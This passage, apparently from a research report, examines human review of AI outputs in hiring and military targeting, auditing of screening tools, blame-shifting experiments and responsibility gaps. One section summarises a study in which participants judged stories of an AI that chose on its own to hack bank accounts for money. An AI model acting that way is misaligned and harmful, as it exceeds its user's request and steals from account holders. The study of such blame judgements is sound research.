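The sample is small and unusual. The researchers contacted 560 people through LinkedIn, of whom 19 took part, and also included one acquaintance and two people referred by others. The study excluded recruiters who had never used generative AI, so it can't show how those who refused it work. Participants described their past work from memory, and three withheld details because of company policy.

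The recruiters may also have overstated their control to sound responsible. The researchers tried to make it easier for them to be candid, but asking whether they had "lost any skills" may have prompted some to say yes. Interviews with 22 volunteers can show that some recruiters do these things, but not how many.

### Target lists in war

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists, with no requirement to check why the system had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Common Dreams, a US news site, reports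 that another source told +972 a person had to verify a target "for just a few seconds". He said officers had done more checks at first.

Fortune (2024) reported that the system had listed up to 37,000 people with 90% accuracy, but it had not verified these claims, which came from unnamed sources. At that accuracy, up to 3,700 people would have been listed wrongly. Checking that a target was male would not show whether he was the right person.

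One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. At an hour each, the task would take more than 18 years of full-time work. But the number of names may not fully explain why the reviews were so short. The source who described 20-second reviews did dozens a day, and even 50 of them take less than 17 minutes. Unless he had a lot of other work, he could have spent longer on each, so the lack of any requirement to check may have mattered as much as the number of names.

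Israel's military, the IDF, told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It called the system in question "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful.

The two accounts conflict over what the system produced, and less directly over how its output was checked. The IDF described its rules, while the officers described what they did, and officers can break a rule or apply it in 20 seconds. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, finds the accounts partly compatible and identifies the main issue as what happens after the machine first analyzes the data.

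Other reporting supports the claim that volume limited review. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence source who told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". According to a later NZ Herald report based on more than a dozen interviews, some people familiar with the IDF's practices thought automation had made it easier to generate large numbers of targets quickly.

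The best public information from 2026 is about the US war with Iran, but most of it comes from commanders and press reports rather than from the people reviewing targets. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that the US military's Maven Smart System suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Some accounts credit this work to Anthropic's Claude, but Claude is only one part of Maven (Defense One, 2026).

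Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US operation, said in March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop reports that he also said AI could cut some work from hours or days to seconds. He was describing how fast the tools process data, which does not show how long anyone spent on a target.

The pace of the strikes can't settle that either. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That is one every 86 seconds, but 20 teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners may have approved many targets before the war began.

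A system can also alert a commander to a target that would otherwise have been missed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had overlooked. The ground commander, who might not have considered a strike without that detection, called one in. It killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected.

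David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general quoted by Task & Purpose, distinguishes AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. A ranked list is hard to place in either category, because officers may decide on every strike while the software's ranking determines which targets they consider first.

In 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement. It accepts that commanders may use AI tools to support decisions, and says that well-designed tools may reduce harm to civilians. But the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* warns that military AI often increases the risks.

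Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that approval by a person may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Two months later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the remarks AsiaOne quoted, he did not say who would make the list of targets or how long anyone would have to review it (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An officer who spent 20 seconds approving each name on a machine-made list would arguably satisfy Bessent's wording.

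### Why feeling in control proves little

Recruiters and officers both said they had more to review than they could examine closely. The officers gave a figure for the time they spent, while the recruiters said more generally that they did not double-check. Both groups could consult a fuller source, such as a transcript or the raw intelligence, but some said that they or their colleagues rarely did.

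An officer sees the name of each man the system has wrongly listed, so spending more time on the evidence could save that man. In hiring, the people harmed by a mistake are usually missing from the list, so a recruiter would not find them by spending more time on the 75 approved applicants.

Someone who works from such a list would probably still feel in control. The recruiter who moved applicants forward "almost blindly" said she was in control because she was "still the responsible one" and the bot did only what she told it. But being responsible for a result doesn't mean she can notice a mistake in it. People are also poor judges of how much a tool affects them. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor shifted their choices towards those recommendations.

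These accounts may also be self-serving. Recruiters who fear that AI will replace them have a reason to stress their own judgement, and commanders have a reason to reassure the public. The Israeli officers' admissions are more credible in one respect, because few people want to call themselves a rubber stamp. But the admissions also shift some blame to the machine.

People who report little control could also be mistaken, and practices differ between workplaces. The Danish recruiters, for example, appear from their records to have found most of their contacts outside the algorithm's list.

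Better evidence would come from logs of how long each review took, whether the reviewer opened the underlying material, and how often reviewers rejected wrong suggestions compared with right ones. Such a comparison may be impossible for US air strikes, because it requires knowing which strikes relied on machine learning. A military spokesperson told Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, that the military cannot tell which ones did.

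## Auditing the options that were left out

An employer can't tell from its own records whether its shortlists miss good people, because the records show only how the people it hired performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes, or "labels", exist only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) finds the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, lending and hiring.

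A statistician can try to fill the gap by assuming that rejected applicants would have done about as well as similar applicants who got through. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the data can give only a partial answer if the decision maker saw information missing from the records. A full answer also requires every kind of applicant to have had some chance of selection, and a tool with a fixed cut-off breaks that condition. If it never lists anyone without a degree, the firm has no selected applicants without degrees to compare with the rejected ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision maker saw.

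### Retraining on the tool's own choices

Retraining a hiring tool on the results of its own selections tends to correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. Suppose 60% of self-taught programmers would do well in a job, but the firm's records contain only five of them, of whom one did well. The tool estimates their chance of success at 20% and lists only applicants above 50%, so it lists no self-taught programmers. A year later the firm has hundreds of new results, but its records still contain only the same five self-taught programmers. If the tool's initial estimate had been too high, the firm would have hired some, seen how they did and lowered the estimate.

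Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated this process for a lender. One group made up 15% of applicants, and they deleted every good borrower in that group from the initial data. The model then approved applicants and retrained on the results for 12 rounds. In one version, it never approved anyone from the group, while a model that started with representative data approved 58.6% of the group's applicants.

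The lender's own accuracy check would have hidden the failure. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that the model scores a random good borrower above a random bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The flawed model scored 0.795 and the sound one 0.779 on the cases a real lender could check, but on a representative sample they scored 0.671 and 0.777.

Prejudice in the earlier selections can reverse this effect. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) considers a manager who hires Black applicants only if they seem much better than white ones. The few Black employees in the records will then tend to be excellent, so a model trained on job performance may rate Black applicants more highly. This requires the manager to have noticed real signs of quality that the data lack. A model trained instead on who got hired would copy the manager's prejudice.

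### How the stages combine

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a firm over a year. The tool shortlists 60 men and 40 women, and the manager hires 10% of those shortlisted from each group.

| Stage | Men | Women | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by the tool | 60 of 500 (12%) | 40 of 500 (8%) | 0.67 |
| Hired from the list | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Whole process | 6 of 500 (1.2%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 0.67 |

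An audit has to start from the applications to detect the selection-rate ratio of 0.67, which is well below the four-fifths benchmark. An audit of the manager's decisions alone would miss the disparity, because she treated the men and women she saw alike.

Two stages can also each pass the 0.8 threshold while the process as a whole fails it. Suppose a larger firm has 5,000 male and 5,000 female applicants. Its tool shortlists 1,000 men and 820 women, so women's selection rate is 0.82 of men's. Its managers then hire 100 of the shortlisted men and 67 of the shortlisted women, and the ratio of hiring rates is again about 0.82. Over the whole process, women's chance of a job is 0.67 of men's. To reach 0.8 overall, the ratios must average about 0.89 across two stages, or about 0.96 across five, the number of stages in Surati and colleagues' account of recruiting.

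Selection-rate ratios always multiply across stages. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) studies a measure that compares only qualified people, but proves that its ratios multiply only on the assumption that both stages define "qualified" the same way. Suppose 100 men and 100 women could do a job, but only 80 of the men and 50 of the women have had the advice needed to write a good résumé. A tool that lists everyone with a good résumé is fair if "qualified" means having a good résumé, but the capable women are only 0.625 times as likely as the capable men to be listed.

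Bower and colleagues also show when a correction at one stage works as well as a correction at another. In their example, a firm has 90 majority and ten minority applicants, interviews 20 of them and hires two. Tripling minority applicants' relative chance of an interview produces 0.5 minority hires on average, as does tripling their relative chance of a job after the interview. But a later stage can't always make up for an earlier one. If only one minority applicant is interviewed, the manager can hire at most one.

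The effect of correcting a shortlist can also shrink at the next stage. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, used records of 799,108 applicants to eight US technology firms to simulate shortlists with equal numbers of men and women. In jobs where women were a minority of applicants, they made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the simulated shortlists and 41% of finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, they made up only 36% of finalists.

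The manager in their model applies the same standard to everyone. The drop occurs because women are under a third of the applicants, so a tool that fills half the list with women has to go further down its ranking of women than of men. A manager with similar criteria will therefore find the listed women weaker, on average, than the listed men. If her criteria had nothing in common with the tool's, women would get half the jobs, and if the criteria were identical, the balanced list would have no effect. The estimated correlation between the manager's criteria and the tool's averaged 0.43.

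An auditor who examined only this manager would make the opposite mistake from the one in the table. Starting from equal numbers of men and women and ending with 41% women means that women were selected at about 0.69 times the rate of men, which looks like discrimination. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers had to infer the tool's and the manager's scores from past yes-or-no decisions, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest listing strong candidates whom managers tend to overlook.

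### Sending test applications

One way to check a tool for bias is to test it with matched applications. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Eight language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, rated women moderately higher than men. Most also rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones.

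Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, found the reverse. They put different names on 554 résumés and used three language models to select the 10% that best matched each job description. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. The studies used different models, jobs and scoring methods, so both results can be right. An employer can't infer from either study which group its own tool favors, especially since the models tested are now old.

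Such tests are easy to run for anyone with access to the tool, but they detect only bias linked to the details the auditor changes. A tool that deletes names before scoring would pass a test that changes only names, even if it marked applicants down for attending a women's college. The tests also can't show whether the tool drops the best applicants, because the auditor never learns how anyone would have performed.

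### Interviewing people from below the cut

The most direct way to find out what a tool misses is to interview a random sample of the people it rejects. Suppose our manager interviews 200 rejected applicants over several years and finds ten she would gladly have hired. That is 5%, or about 25 of the 490 applicants left off each list. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 13 to 44, but without the sample she would have no estimate.

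In the lending simulation, approving a random 1% of rejected applicants raised the approval rate for the excluded group from zero to 14.6%, still far below the 58.6% that a sound model approved. Chien and colleagues point out that small groups take a long time to reach. If self-taught programmers are 1% of rejected applicants and the manager interviews one rejected applicant at random per vacancy, she will meet a self-taught programmer about once every 100 vacancies.

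Random approval can also hurt the people it selects, since a borrower who can't repay a loan ends up with a worse credit record. A random interview does less harm than a random loan or a random job, because the manager can still reject the applicant. But it takes up the applicant's time and one of the manager's ten slots, and an applicant who wasn't chosen may reasonably ask why someone with the same résumé got an interview by chance.

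The researchers also tested telling rejected applicants what they could change to win approval. If everyone made the suggested changes, the excluded group's approval rate would rise to 41.6%. This approach works less well if applicants can meet the model's criteria without becoming better borrowers.

### A bonus for uncertainty

A tool can favour applicants whose chances it can only estimate roughly, instead of choosing at random. Suppose it gives one applicant a 30% chance of being hired after an interview, with a margin of two points either way, and another a 25% chance, with a margin of ten. A conventional tool picks the first. A tool that ranks people by the top of the range picks the second, because 35 is higher than 32. If applicants like the second do badly, the margin for them soon narrows and the advantage it gives them shrinks.

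*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this idea on a large US company's past applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The table compares the company's recruiters with two models that updated their estimates as results came in.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Hires per 100 interviews |
|---|---|---|
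| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10 |
| Model without a bonus | 4.2% | 32 |
| Model with a bonus | 24.3% | 27 |

The model with a bonus for uncertainty produced five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the conventional model, but both did far better than the recruiters. The bonus led the model to select more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews, even without a diversity target, because the company had interviewed few people like them and its predictions for them were therefore less certain.

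These results come from archival data, so they face the selective labels problem too. Neither model could learn from applicants the company had never interviewed, and the hiring rates in the table are estimates based on similar applicants who did get interviews. Those estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted promising people in ways the records don't show. Li and colleagues could check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters granted interviews more readily than others. If recruiters could spot such people, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better than those chosen by lenient ones, but they did not.

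Other employers could use the same natural experiment, since a lenient recruiter interviews people whom a strict one would have dropped. Its main limitation is that it provides no evidence about applicants whom every recruiter would reject. The researchers also counted a hire as a success, so a model trained this way would learn any prejudice the interviewers had. Performance ratings were available for only a small number of employees.

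### Keeping a record of exclusions

All these methods are easier to use if the employer has records of who was in the pool and why each person left it. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) shows what happens without such records. Galdón-Clavell audited the job-placement service of Barcelona's city council, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Analysts at the service search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, then draw up a shortlist for the employer.

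Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so their hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's, which was not a significant difference. The gap was wider in some shortlists. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. The ratio was 0.758 for full-time jobs and 1.03 for part-time jobs. The overall hiring figure is uncertain because the service doesn't systematically collect results from employers.

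The audit couldn't establish what caused these gaps. Nobody had recorded which keywords the analysts searched for, whether they used the platform's filters for sex and age, which candidates the search left out, or why analysts rejected others. TalentClue kept its ranking method secret even from the service. The data also lacked qualifications and experience, so differences in these might explain part of the gaps. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The service may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

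The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit's conclusion would have depended on when it was done. Overall shortlisting rates also halved, which alone would shrink the gap in percentage points. But if there were about as many men as women each year, the lower rate divided by the higher rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so the balance also improved.

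A useful record would include the search terms, the version of the tool, everyone eligible, and the step at which each rejected person was excluded. Storing this is cheap, but the firm would be keeping personal data about people it never hired, and those people could use the record as evidence in court.

### New York City's published audits

The largest collection of published audits comes from New York City, which has required yearly bias audits of some automated hiring tools since July 2023. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116. Of these, 53% reported at least one ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race.

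*Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study, collected 386 ratios from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. Although 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, which seems more reassuring, the other 4% average roughly one low ratio per report.

The audits reveal little about shortlists. For tools that give scores, they compare the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1, even if only the top ten scorers reach the manager's list and nine of them are men. The cut-off can even change which group appears to be ahead. When Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score the original teaching applications out of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White ones to get a 5 but less likely to get at least a 4, though these estimates were imprecise.

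The data behind the audits were often poor. Employers may pool their data, so a firm can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants. At least one audit used randomly generated scores. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, and 28% could be under a milder assumption.

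In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, as *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city struggled to detect violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which itself conducts the kind of audit employers must post.

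The city received only two complaints in two years, but applicants often don't know that software screened them, so the low number is weak evidence that the tools work well. Regulators can instead examine the tools directly. Wilson and Caliskan describe a British audit that found fairness and privacy problems in AI recruitment software, after which the Information Commissioner's Office made nearly 300 recommendations.

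## Who is blamed and who should be

An audit can show that a tool dropped a good applicant, but not who should answer for it. The recruiter who moved applicants forward "almost blindly" believed that she should answer for it herself, while others might blame the firm that bought the tool or the company that built it. Economists have studied whom people blame by letting them pay to punish each other. Whether the blame is deserved is a separate, moral question.

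### Blame moves to the person who picks

In Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), students in Zurich played a game in groups of four. One player, called the dictator, chose how to divide 20 points. The fair split gave everyone 5. The unfair split gave 9 each to the dictator and a second player, and 1 each to two recipients. The dictator could also delegate the choice to the second player, who couldn't refuse and always earned the same as the dictator. Afterwards, one recipient could spend a point to deduct up to seven points from the others. The recipients stated in advance how many points they would deduct in each situation. The table shows the average deductions when the split was unfair.

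| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from the dictator | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after delegation (separate version) | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Dictators who delegated to the second player escaped about 70% of the punishment. Many seem to have expected this, because 56% of them delegated when recipients could punish, compared with 17% when recipients could not. Delegating also earned the most points, averaging 5.93, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. In other groups, which played ten rounds, recipients continued to punish mainly the second player, and dictators delegated more often in the later rounds.

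Delegating to a second player shifted the punishment without reducing it. Recipients took about five points in total from the dictator and the second player, whichever of them had chosen the unfair split. When dictators could delegate only to a die, the total was 5.0 points after a dictator's unfair choice and 3.7 after an unfair roll. Fining a die has no effect, and recipients punished the dictator only partly for the roll. Fining an algorithm has no effect either, so some of the blame for its choices might fall on nobody.

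Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that predicts these punishments better than models based on outcomes or intentions. A player's share of responsibility is the amount by which her action raised the probability of the unfair result, divided by the total increase. In the main version, 6 of the 36 dictators chose the unfair split themselves, and 20 delegated to second players, of whom 8 chose it. The chance of an unfair result was 39% at the start. Delegating raised it to 40%, and a second player's unfair choice raised it to 100%. This makes the dictator's share about 2%, though recipients directed about a quarter of the punishment at dictators who had delegated. But the measure depends on how likely recipients believed the unfair result was at each stage, and they didn't know these frequencies.

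### A second player with only bad options

The second player in Zurich could always choose the fair split, but a manager with a closed shortlist may have no fair option if the tool has left out the person who deserved the job. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, tested a situation closer to the manager's. Their dictators could give everyone $5 or choose between two unfair splits. Both unfair splits gave $9 each to the dictator and the second player, $2 to one recipient and nothing to the other. If the dictator delegated, the second player could decide only which recipient got the $2.

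In the version in Oexl's thesis, delegating lowered the average punishment of dictators from $2.58 to $1.92 and raised that of second players from $0.95 to $1.72. Dictators escaped about a quarter of the punishment, a much smaller share than in Zurich, perhaps because everyone could see that delegating guaranteed an unfair result. But recipients still punished second players for an unfair result those players could not have prevented. Bartling and Fischbacher's measure can't explain this, because it gives the second player no responsibility when the result is already certain to be unfair.

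In another version, the second player only pressed a button that made a computer choose between the two unfair splits. Delegating then raised the second player's punishment from $1.06 to $1.20, an increase that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that people attract blame by choosing, even when the options are equally bad. The evidence is thin, because the button version had only 32 recipients, compared with 81 in the other, and the difference between the two versions was borderline significant.

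If the same holds in hiring, people will blame a manager more for picking one of ten names than for approving a single name, even though the tool has more control over the result when it supplies only one. The manager may underestimate this extra blame. The researchers asked a few second players, who expected delegation to raise their punishment by $0.37, about half the true increase.

Oexl also describes a possible case from business. The drug company Merck sold the rights to a cancer drug to a smaller firm, Ovation, which raised the drug's price more than tenfold. The public generally did not hold Merck responsible, although Merck may have charged so much for the rights that Ovation had to raise the price to avoid a loss.

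Delegation doesn't always protect people from blame. In the experiment in *Shifting Blame?*, the decision maker kept the choice but could have a spokesperson announce it. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair split. They may have resented what looked like hiding. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* objects that experiments of this kind measure wrongdoing only indirectly, because they treat an unequal split of money as immoral. The players also knew who had done what, whereas a rejected applicant usually gets an email with no explanation.

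### When an AI gives the advice

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, asked people to choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some first read advice, written by another person or by GPT-4, to take one of the options. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a chooser, who lost three points for each point spent.

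The evaluators spent 5.41 points on average to punish a selfish choice made without advice. This fell to 4.34 if the chooser had followed advice to be selfish, and rose to 6.12 if the chooser had ignored advice to share. The punishment was practically the same whether the advice came from a human or an AI. They also divided 100 points of responsibility between selfish choosers and the advisers they had followed. They gave 36 to an AI adviser and 38 to a human one, and the rest to the chooser.

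Most people therefore treat following an AI's advice as a partial excuse, about as good as following a person's. But the choosers could see both options, and the evaluators couldn't punish an adviser, so the experiment can't show whom the evaluators would have fined if the adviser had hidden an option.

Delegating a decision may protect people more than asking for advice. In a laboratory experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (*Hiding Behind Machines*) found that people avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. That seems to contradict the Zurich result, in which a die gave dictators less protection than a person did. People may see a machine as able to make a decision and a die as random, but neither experiment compared a machine with a die.

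In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read short stories about an AI that stole money by hacking bank accounts, and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user ordered the hacking, the user's blame averaged 87 and the AI's 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the user's blame averaged 50 and the AI's 74. In a reversed story, where an AI asked a person for money and the person chose to hack, the person's blame was about 94 and the AI's about 25. Participants mainly blamed whoever chose the harmful method, but they blamed a human more than an AI for the same choice.

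Participants blamed the user less when the story included a developer who had released the AI without security tests, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Describing the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same. A firm that hires through several linked products might also be blamed less. However, participants were judging fictional bank thefts, and nobody in the stories picked from a list.

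People also blame users for trusting an AI too much. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants faulted the human in every scenario, mostly because the person should have understood what the AI could and couldn't do. Others blamed the developer. Yet Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, cite US experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation than for following it. A manager who expects to be judged the same way has a reason to stay within the tool's list, even when she doubts it.

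### The applicant in eleventh place

Recipients fined a powerless second player, which shows that people assign blame this way, but not that they are right to. To work out who deserves blame, we can consider Nadia, a well-qualified applicant for our manager's vacancy. The tool ranks her 11th, and the manager sees only ten names.

Nobody has necessarily wronged Nadia by leaving her off the shortlist. If 30 of the 500 applicants are well qualified, at least 20 of them will miss a list of ten, whoever draws it up. But suppose the tool also wrongly marks down career breaks, which have no bearing on this job, and Nadia spent two years caring for her father. Without that penalty, she would have ranked fourth and the manager would have hired her. The table shows what the people involved knew, what they could have changed and what their employers had asked them to check.

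| Party | Knew | Could have changed | Had to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That career breaks lower the score, but nothing about Nadia | How the tool treats career breaks | Overall accuracy |
| Firm's head of hiring | That the manager would never see 490 applicants, but not why the tool dropped them | The tool, the length of the list and access to the other applicants | That the developer had supplied an audit |
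| Manager | That other people had applied, but not who | Which of the ten to hire, or whether to hire any of them | The ten listed applicants |

Nobody had to check the applicants just below the cut, where the fault did its damage.

### The manager's power to refuse

The argument for holding the manager responsible starts from her authority. She made the hire and nobody forced her to. She could have turned down all ten applicants, demanded more names or refused to use the tool. If making the final decision doesn't make her responsible for it, then requiring a human to make that decision gives Nadia nobody to complain to.

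The usual reply is that responsibility requires knowledge and control, and the manager had little of either in Nadia's case. She could reject anyone on the shortlist, but she didn't know that Nadia had applied, and rejecting all ten would have left the post empty without revealing the eleventh candidate.

Philosophers disagree about whether people can be responsible for what they do if they had no alternative. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that someone who does wrong for her own reasons is responsible even if, unknown to her, a bystander would have forced her to do it had she decided not to. If he is right, the manager's lack of options doesn't by itself clear her of blame. But his example doesn't show that she is to blame, because the person in it decides to do wrong, and the manager made no decision about Nadia.

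Her ignorance excuses her only if she couldn't reasonably have done anything about it. If she had a "view all applicants" button and time to use it, or if she noticed that all ten shortlisted applicants had unbroken careers and didn't ask why, she is partly to blame. She is also fully responsible for how she chose among the ten. If she picked a weak applicant because he had been to her old university, the tool's treatment of Nadia doesn't excuse that choice.

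### The people who set the criteria

If responsibility goes with control, most of it belongs to the developer and the firm, because they made the decisions that kept Nadia off the list. They had months to think about those decisions, while the manager had an afternoon, and the decisions affected every vacancy the tool handled. The firm also saved money by not paying anyone to read 500 applications.

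The developer and the head of hiring can reply that they did not foresee what would happen to Nadia. The developer had never heard of her, and the head of hiring didn't know that the tool penalized career breaks.

But people can be responsible for a harm without knowing who will suffer it. A builder who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't know who was walking below. The developer's responsibility depends on whether the developer could foresee this kind of harm, and here the developer knew that applicants would lose points for a career break regardless of their ability. Knowing only that the tool would make some mistakes would not be enough, because every way of choosing ten people from 500, including skimming, makes some mistakes.

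The head of hiring is harder to judge. She didn't know about the penalty, and the developer may have refused to explain the scores, as TalentClue refused to explain its ranking to Barcelona's job-placement service. But she chose to rely on a tool she couldn't inspect. She also decided that the manager would see only ten names, which removed the easiest way to discover a mistake. She could have sent the developer two copies of an application that differed only in a career break. Her ignorance is a weak excuse if such a test was easy to run and she had the authority to demand it.

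The developer can point out that the firm set the cut-off at ten, and the firm can point out that the developer wrote the scoring rule. Both are right that the other contributed, since Nadia would have reached the manager if either had acted differently. But it doesn't follow that each is only half responsible. If two people push a car off a cliff together, each has done something seriously wrong, and neither can halve the blame by pointing to the other. Leib and colleagues' evaluators had to divide a fixed total of responsibility, so their answers can't show whether people would naturally divide it.

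### When nobody could have known

The penalty for career breaks was easy to find. Suppose instead that the tool had retrained itself on managers' past choices and now marked down applications with an odd combination of details that Nadia's happened to contain. Nobody chose this rule, and no reasonable test would have revealed it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create cases like this, in which a machine's makers and users can't predict what it will do and so can't fairly be blamed. He called this a responsibility gap.

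Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, summarize the debate that followed. They cite Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who in 2021 divided the gap into four. In Nadia's case, these would be:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for leaving her out.
- **Moral accountability:** nobody can give her the reason.
- **Public accountability:** if the employer is a city council, nobody can explain the decision to the public.
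- **Active responsibility:** nobody had the job of preventing it.

The last of these is the easiest to close, because a firm can assign duties before anything goes wrong. It could, for example, make the head of hiring responsible for having someone interview one rejected applicant per vacancy and for suspending the tool if too many of those interviewed turn out to be good. If she neglects this and the tool goes on dropping people like Nadia, she is to blame, because she knew her duties and could have carried them out, even though she could not have predicted what the tool would do. Records showing why the tool dropped each applicant would also help to close the two accountability gaps.

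Assigning duties can't guarantee that someone will be at fault when a mistake happens. The head of hiring might do everything right and still miss Nadia, since one interview per vacancy covers very few of the 490. Peter Königs, whom Tibebu and Shemtaga place among the sceptics, questions whether such gaps in responsibility are a real problem. Careful people sometimes cause harm without being at fault, and a conscientious recruiter reading applications on paper might also have overlooked Nadia. The comparison with a recruiter is weaker if the tool repeats its mistake across thousands of vacancies, because then failing to look for patterns is itself a fault.

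According to the same summary, Trystan Goetze defends a form of vicarious responsibility, in which people answer for a harm they didn't culpably cause. On this view, even if no one is to blame, the firm could owe Nadia an apology and a fresh look at her application simply because the tool was acting on its behalf.

### A proof that some responsibility must go missing

Tibebu and Shemtaga go further than Matthias and try to prove that in some groups of people and AI systems, nobody can allocate responsibility properly. They require four things of any allocation:

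1. Only those who affected the outcome have a share.
2. Nobody's share is greater than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given their own action and what they knew.
3. At least one share is large enough to matter.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies when people and AI systems influence each other in a loop. Each AI system has an autonomy score between 0 and 1, calculated by multiplying how far it acts outside human approval by how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that if the lowest score in the loop is *L*, there are some outcomes that nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − *L*. With *n* members, the shares of responsibility then add up to at most *n*(1 − *L*), which is less than 1 whenever *L* is above 1 − 1/*n*.

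The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of one manager and one tool. Suppose the tool scores 0.8 for acting outside approval and 0.75 for independent beliefs, so *L* is 0.6. Neither member's share can exceed 0.4, which leaves at least 20% of the responsibility unassigned. According to the theorem, auditing cannot fix this unless it also makes the tool less autonomous.

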